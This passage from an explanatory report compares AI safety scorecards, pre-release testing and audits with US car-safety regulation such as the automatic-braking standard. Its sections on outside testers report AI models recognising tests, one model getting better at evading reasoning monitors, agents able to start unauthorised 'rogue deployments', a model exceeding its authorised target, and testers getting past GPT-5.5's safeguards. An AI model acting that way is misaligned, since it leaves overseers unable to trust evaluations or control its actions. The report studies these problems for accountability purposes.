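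*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two scorers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this modest rate partly to vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children", which makes it hard to decide whether a company has kept its commitment.

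The average score was 53 percent, and scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The security of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, whether one uses the 17 percent in the paper's abstract or the 23 percent in its results section. The two figures differ only because of how Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the table gives it full marks.

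Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no models that produce either and got full marks automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84 percent.

A zero in this study means that the search found too little published evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Companies averaged 64 percent on that commitment. That score is probably the study's best measure of whether companies kept their promises, because a company that promised to publish and did not has broken its promise.

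### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers led from Stanford University have run a broader index since 2023. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Developers get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage disclosure as well as measure it.

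The researchers changed how they gathered evidence between editions. The table draws on the history in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which appears to be the latest edition.

| Edition | Source of the evidence | Developers | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers' own searches | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports that developers submitted | 14 | 58 | 85 |
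| December 2025 | Seven developers' reports, six that the researchers wrote | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, so they cannot explain the 21-point rise. Much of the rise came from asking developers for information. In their 2024 reports, developers published previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which was a real gain for readers. It is weaker evidence that developers had become more open of their own accord, because they were answering a questionnaire. Some answers were also easy to give, such as confirming that they had not used human workers to create training data.

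### Did disclosure really fall in 2025?

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept nine. They made several indicators stricter and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Of the 23 developers they contacted, seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as in 2024. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, from public sources.

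The six companies that didn't submit a report averaged 25 points, and the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. Outsiders cannot find unpublished information, which lowers the scores of companies that don't submit a report. But secretive companies may also be less willing to take part. Wan and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes, which a search should find. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5.

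The companies that didn't submit reports therefore scored about three-quarters as much as the rest on indicators where the method could make little difference, but less than half as much overall. If they had scored three-quarters as much on every indicator, the average for all 13 companies would have been about 48 instead of 41. By this estimate, the missing reports explain seven or eight of the 17 points. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only six indicators.

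Following individual companies is a better test. The table shows the nine that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. An asterisk means the researchers wrote the company's 2025 report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic* | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
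| Mistral* | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

The 2025 paper prints two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher ones, which reproduce the published average.

The seven companies without an asterisk wrote their own reports in both years. Their average fell only from 56 to 54, even though several indicators had become stricter, so most of the headline fall comes from changes in which companies were scored and who wrote the reports. Among the seven, IBM and Writer made large gains while the other five scored lower.

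Some of those losses reflected a real drop in disclosure. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. A year later, neither disclosed the equivalent for its new model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. Mistral's fall has two causes that are hard to separate. The researchers wrote its report, and the company's flagship model was no longer one that anyone could download.

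The 2025 edition also covers safeguards. Eight of the 13 developers listed the measures they had added to the model late in training, and five of those explained which risk each measure addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published an evaluation of how well the measures worked. No developer released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat an evaluation.

### Agents with no safety documents of their own

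A developer can be fairly open about a model and still publish little about the products that use it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They drew on documentation, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved.

Eight of the 45 items concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information on all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about third-party testing for 23. *The AI Agent Index*, an earlier edition by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), had also found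 plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different rules, so their numbers are not comparable.

The only four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others ran on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, whose card describes the model rather than the agent. The agent's builder decides which tools it can use and when it must ask for permission, and the model's card doesn't cover those choices.

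### A panel that gives grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on judgement, whereas the indexes described so far award points for specific items. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

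| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The weakest area was preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where the highest grade was a D+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. This criticism is a fair use of published documents, since anyone can compare a pledge's old and new wording.

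Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 edition and this one, but missed a C+ by 0.02 of a point. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel.

Besides what developers publish about themselves, the evidence includes news reports and results from safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that researchers put to the models. The institute also sent companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore score lower for disagreeing with a policy, even if its safeguards were excellent.

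The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover GPT-5.6 or any GPT-6 model. The Stanford-led researchers spent a year on their 2025 edition, and the OpenAI model they scored was o3.

### Publishing and doing

A company can gain points for disclosure by describing a safeguard, whether or not the safeguard works, while a score for conduct would depend on what the company does. Disclosure and conduct are the same only when the conduct being scored is publishing, as when a company releases a model's weights or keeps a promise to report.

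IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the transparency index, but in the White House study it scored 53 percent overall and zero for red-teaming. OpenAI came first in the White House study and scored 35 on the transparency index. Both results can be right, because the transparency index covers matters such as energy use and the cost of training, which the White House commitments did not mention. IBM also filled in the index's questionnaire carefully, and Wan and colleagues report that nearly all its answers follow the format of the examples they had supplied. Its score is good evidence that IBM is open, but does not show that its models are safer than other developers' models.

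A published statement can also give too favourable a picture. Scorers reward disclosures like OpenAI's March 2026 figure for the monitoring of its coding agents, but reading alone could not have revealed the gap that METR later estimated from inside the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

A company's silence about a safeguard is even harder to interpret, because the company may lack the safeguard or may have it and keep it secret. Suppose that eight of 16 companies run a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights, but only two publish anything about it. A scorer would give two companies a point and 14 a zero, even though six of those 14 have the programme. Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about security, so the low score for protecting weights in the White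 House study may partly reflect caution.

Scorers also miss information. For the six reports they wrote themselves in 2025, the Stanford-led researchers ran an AI search agent alongside their own search. The agent found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and they found information the agent had missed on eight. When they sent all 13 developers their draft scores, the replies raised the average score by almost ten points.

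The agent index handles missing information better than the others. It records "None found" when the researchers found no public information about a feature and "None" only when they confirmed that the feature was absent. The braking pledge's tables needed the same distinction for Jaguar Land Rover's zeros. Without the developer's help or access to its systems, an outsider can rarely establish whether a feature marked "None found" exists.

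### The developers' replies

Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can scrutinise open models.

The argument has some force for filters and monitoring, which a developer cannot impose on copies that other people run. It is much weaker for the rest of the index. Mistral also received Fs for its safety framework and governance, and a company can publish a risk policy or protect whistleblowers whether or not it releases its weights. At least one of Mistral's main models, Mistral Medium 3, which the transparency index scored in 2025, was also closed.

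Other developers have defended withholding information. Google told the Stanford-led researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold training details, but a poor reason to withhold which products have a given safeguard, because customers need to know that.

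One developer that refused to take part in 2025 said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

Companies have also claimed more than the scorers would accept. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, as evidence that it had kept its White House commitment on outside reporting. That may be true, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

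Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries in the agent index. Most did not respond, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Who the scorers are

None of the AI scorers seems to have a funder with as direct a stake in accurate results as the insurers that fund IIHS. Most are academics working on fellowships or stipends. The White House study had one author on a Stanford fellowship, and the agent index had two supported by MATS, a research training programme. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers volunteered.

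Some of the academics have had ties to the industry, which they disclose in more detail than most. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote both the transparency index and the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the 2025 paper, the team had settled the scores by then and Klyman did no further work on them. Percy Liang, another author of the index, co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score.

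The scorers behind these four publications are also not fully independent of one another. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study took its method from the index. Stephen Casper, a senior author of the agent index, reviewed the transparency index's 2025 indicators. If these scorers agree that developers publish too little about safety, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had never worked together.

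Like Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it scores. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That does not make the grades wrong, but it matters more than it did for cars, where anyone who doubted Consumer Reports' count could look up the same models and count again. Wang and colleagues make a similar check possible by publishing a reason and a reference for each of their 480 scores. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a company's F reflects broad agreement or a few very harsh reviewers.

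## Outside testers and auditors with access to the models

AI developers let a few outside organisations try models before release, and sometimes let them see internal records and question staff. This work is the nearest equivalent to a track test of automatic emergency braking, but AI developers have more control over it than car makers have over track tests. Consumer Reports can buy any car it likes from a dealership, whereas outsiders need an AI company's permission to try an unreleased model.

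### What the testers get

Two of the main testers are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what models can do and tries to get past developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' success at cyber tasks in four bands of difficulty, from novice to expert. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and concentrates on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the announcement gave no results.

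Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests on these versions show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Outside testers have usually had little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing dates from system cards and METR's reports. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. Apollo had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. Tests this short can still find real problems, but testers who find none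 may simply have run out of time.

Some testers now get much more than access to the model. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", copies running without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

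Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company kept the right to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

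The terms of METR's work with Anthropic varied widely within one year. METR (2026) could use Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to test it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could draw only on the company's internal report.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | Anthropic's power over the text |
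|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report's section on automated research | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The model, for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the August risk report's section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
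| Study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (August to October) | Scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public might not know that a critical review existed. Anthropic reduced this risk in the first case by letting METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. The heaviest redactions came with the fullest access, which is not surprising, since reviewers with more access see more confidential information.

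### Where testers and developers disagreed

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had mastered most of the company's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

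Anthropic disclosed in the model's public system card that five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer, and that it had then gone back to them. METR, which could question the company, also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen who thought it unlikely and one missing answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue. It is a small example of a false statement rather than an incomplete one, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. There is no sign that it did so to mislead. Anthropic told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct the report.

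METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a bigger weakness in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent, which is not very low. METR rejected most of Anthropic's argument but still agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

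The August risk report led to a disagreement about one number. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty.

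The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. The company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

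METR's estimate for October was about two, though most of the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR measured progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the baseline in Anthropic's policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and was giving a personal view. The estimates are too uncertain to show that either position is false.

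In April 2026, AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged it the most capable model in the world at individual cyber tasks. AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a general way around the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from exploiting those abilities. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own programme of outside testing had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious attack testers had verified. AISI could not properly check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

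That is right about the fix, but the test was still useful because it exposed a weakness and gave OpenAI a chance to repair it. When a car maker redesigns its brakes after a bad result, the new version usually goes through the same test, as happened with Mazda's CX-5.

### Testing one version and releasing another

A tester who receives a model before launch often gets an unfinished version. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. After such a test, developers can continue training the model or change the filters around it. Most of these changes are probably improvements, but they mean that the published result describes a version no customer can use.

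Meta provided the best-known example in April 2025, when it entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The entry, an experimental version adapted for conversation, came second. The version that Meta released for download was later ranked 32nd. Meta's launch announcement had described the entry as an "experimental chat version", so its claim was not false, but many readers missed the qualification. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe they are, but a developer could use a special version to pass a safety test in the same way.

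Testing an AI model whose weights anyone can download is the closest equivalent to testing a car bought from a dealership. The tester does not have to tell the developer, and the developer cannot change the downloaded copy afterwards. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three, produced with no company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

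For other models, a tester can open an ordinary account after the launch. The tester is then sure to get a version that some customers use, but the developer can replace it the next day, which is a bigger problem than Tesla's change of sensors was for car testers. Testing at this stage also comes too late to prevent any harm that a model does inside the company before its release.

Developers could easily solve part of the problem by recording a fingerprint of the model's weights when a tester finishes, then showing that the released model has the same one. This would have exposed the Llama 4 difference at once, but it would not have settled the question about GPT-5.5, because the doubt there concerned the safeguards as a whole, including parts outside the model.

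### Models that recognise a test

Buying a product from a dealer does not prevent misleading results if the product behaves differently whenever somebody tests it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully control their pollution only during those tests. Customers' cars had the same software, so a tester who bought one and took it to a laboratory would have got the same misleading result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

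Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought it was being tested during an exercise on political flattery, which the testers themselves called "somewhat clumsy". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave the same, so signs of recognition do not prove that a result is wrong.

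The problem seems to be growing. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the recognition problem harder to deal with, because testers look for signs of recognition partly in the model's reasoning.

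Models that recognise tests can distort safety comparisons. Suppose two models both misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The older model recognises 20 percent of tests, so testers see it misbehave in 4 percent of all tests (5 percent of the remaining 80). The newer model recognises 80 percent, so they see it misbehave in 1 percent. The newer model looks four times safer, although both misbehave equally often in real use.

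After a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement. But OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show. The 0 percent result alone therefore cannot show how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from the model getting better at recognising tests.

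Studying what models do in real work is the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents and checking whether its training may have hidden evidence of worse ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

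### Auditing the company

An auditor examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for such audits. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the products the company sells, the models it uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

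Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's findings. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares the first level to the outside testing that companies already arrange, and describes the fourth as strong enough to support international agreements.

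At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on trust. If a developer claims to monitor everything its internal agents do, an auditor with limited access can read the company's documents, question its staff and judge whether the claim is plausible. With access to the code and logs, the auditor can look for activity that never reached a monitor, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Permanent access would also reveal a gap that opened after the first inspection. To rule out deception, the auditor would need proof that the logs were complete, perhaps from hardware that the company could not alter. Nobody has yet shown that this is practical at the scale of a large AI company.

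Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January to promote such audits. AVERI does not intend to become a large auditor itself, though Brundage mentioned plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. METR wrote in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

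METR's recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic comes much closer to an audit, because its staff could compare the companies' claims with internal records. But each exercise covered a particular risk or safeguard and left out most of the company's other practices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which could widen the scope, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

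### Secrets, security and delay

Developers have reasonable objections to deep access. Every outsider who can see a model's weights or a company's security arrangements is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Information about training is also commercially valuable. When Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should not want to publish ways to speed it up.

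The redactions are also convenient for Anthropic, and readers cannot judge which were necessary. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

An outsider who has seen the full text can at least assess the redactions. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) judged the redactions against four published criteria. The public still could not see the redacted text, but no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone that the redactions were reasonable.

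Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, about ways to audit a model without the developer handing it over. This would protect the weights, but developers could still have commercial objections to publishing the results.

Delay is a harder problem when companies release models so often. OpenAI published at least eight system cards and updates in less than 21 weeks of 2026. If one team had spent two weeks on each, about as long as METR had for Opus 5.5, it would have worked on OpenAI alone for 16 of those weeks. Holding every release until testing finished would have slowed the company considerably. This is a good reason to have testers inside the company throughout development, so that most of their work is done before launch, but a weaker reason to skip the final check, since AISI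 needed only six hours to find the weakness in GPT-5.5.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. A second team can repeat a track test with another car and a dummy target, but they could repeat METR's study of Anthropic only if the company gave them access.

### Who pays the tester

METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens, which developers normally sell. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because so many tokens are worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects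 that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can supervise a company of thousands. The six at Anthropic already make up about a sixth of METR's staff.

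METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It rejected most of the company's argument in one review, and in another it found that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. But both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest evaluator that found the risk to be low could have written the same reviews as one that wanted to keep its access. The funding links are a reason to want a second opinion, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

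Each of the other ways to pay for testing has a drawback. If the company pays, as companies pay their financial auditors, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives. Governments pay for AISI and CAISI, which removes the commercial tie, but results may stay secret when they concern national security. Insurers, who already fund IIHS, might also fund AI testing if they covered enough of the damage AI causes.

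*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests another template, Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, and makers take part because a strong rating is valuable to them. This incentive depends on buyers comparing ratings before they choose. Large businesses might do this with AI models, but many of the people an unsafe model could harm will not have bought one.

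Gyges's last objection, which seems the strongest, is that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, and the main consequence would be damage to its reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and a car maker cannot stop IIHS from buying its cars.

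## Legal duties and incident reports

Outside testing of AI models still depends largely on the developers' cooperation, but a law can make a company accountable for what it publishes or require it to report when something goes wrong. US car makers have been subject to such a law since the 1960s. Comparable duties for developers of the most advanced AI models took effect in the European Union in 2025 and in California in 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

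### A certificate that NHTSA can test

Every new car sold in the United States must meet the federal safety standards that apply to it, and its maker must certify that it does. The certificate is a self-report, like the percentages in the braking pledge. NHTSA (2020) explained that makers can rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of running the government's own tests, as long as they take reasonable care and the car would pass if the agency tested it.

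The law imposes two separate duties. The car must meet the standard, and the maker must not issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false or misleading in a material way. A maker that certifies a noncompliant car by honest mistake may have met the second duty, but it has still broken the first and must recall the cars.

NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* (2013) describes how the agency's compliance office checks vehicles. Each year the office buys a selection of new vehicles from dealerships and sends them to independent laboratories. If a car seems to fail, the maker can examine it, review the instruments' calibration and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data, and the office may tell the maker in writing that a recall is indicated. If the maker announces no recall, the case can go to the agency's lawyers, then to a public hearing and a formal decision by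 the head of the agency.

A certificate also covers each car individually. A maker could leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) off one vehicle in twenty under the pledge, but a federal standard that requires AEB would make selling that vehicle illegal.

### What standard 127 requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 is the rule that NHTSA adopted for AEB in May 2024. It applies to all light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so a maker could not offset heavy pickups without AEB against its ordinary cars. It has four main requirements:

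- The car must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph, and for a pedestrian between about 6 and 45 mph.
- In track tests at up to 62 mph, it must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian at all. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.
- It must pass two tests for false alarms.
- It must tell the driver if a fault, or a blocked sensor, leaves the system unable to meet the standard.

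Vehicle makers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except for law enforcement. They may, for example, let the system switch itself off in a towing mode if it cannot work safely with a trailer.

In explaining the rule, NHTSA wrote that voluntary measures should supplement federal standards, not replace them. The pledge covered low-speed braking, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. Ratings also had limits, as only about 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view cameras when these were only part of the ratings programme. NHTSA also doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects people outside the car.

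The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. It expected most cars to need only better software, and about 5 percent to need an extra radar.

### The petitions and the lawsuit

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports car maker. The Alliance wanted the agency to allow contact at up to 6 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. It also wanted drivers to have a switch to turn the system off.

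The main argument was over whether cars could meet the no-contact requirement. In NHTSA's research on 2023 models, only one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and scenario, and the Alliance pointed out that even this car did not pass every run of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car's maker had not designed it to meet the new standard, and that it cost less than the average new car. The agency also cited IIHS's tests at about 43 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024. The law also allows NHTSA to set standards that force makers to develop better technology.

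One car that nearly passes is good evidence that the standard can be met, but weaker evidence that every maker can build every car with enough margin to pass on any attempt, as makers must certify. In November 2024 NHTSA granted only small changes, such as clearer rules on the warning light and sound, and kept the 2029 deadline. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision in *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact*, arguing that many existing systems do not work reliably at higher speeds or protect pedestrians at night.

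The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. The new administration ordered a review of recent rules, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. It was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). By then the government had told the court it was preparing to give makers two more years.

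### The proposed delay to 2031

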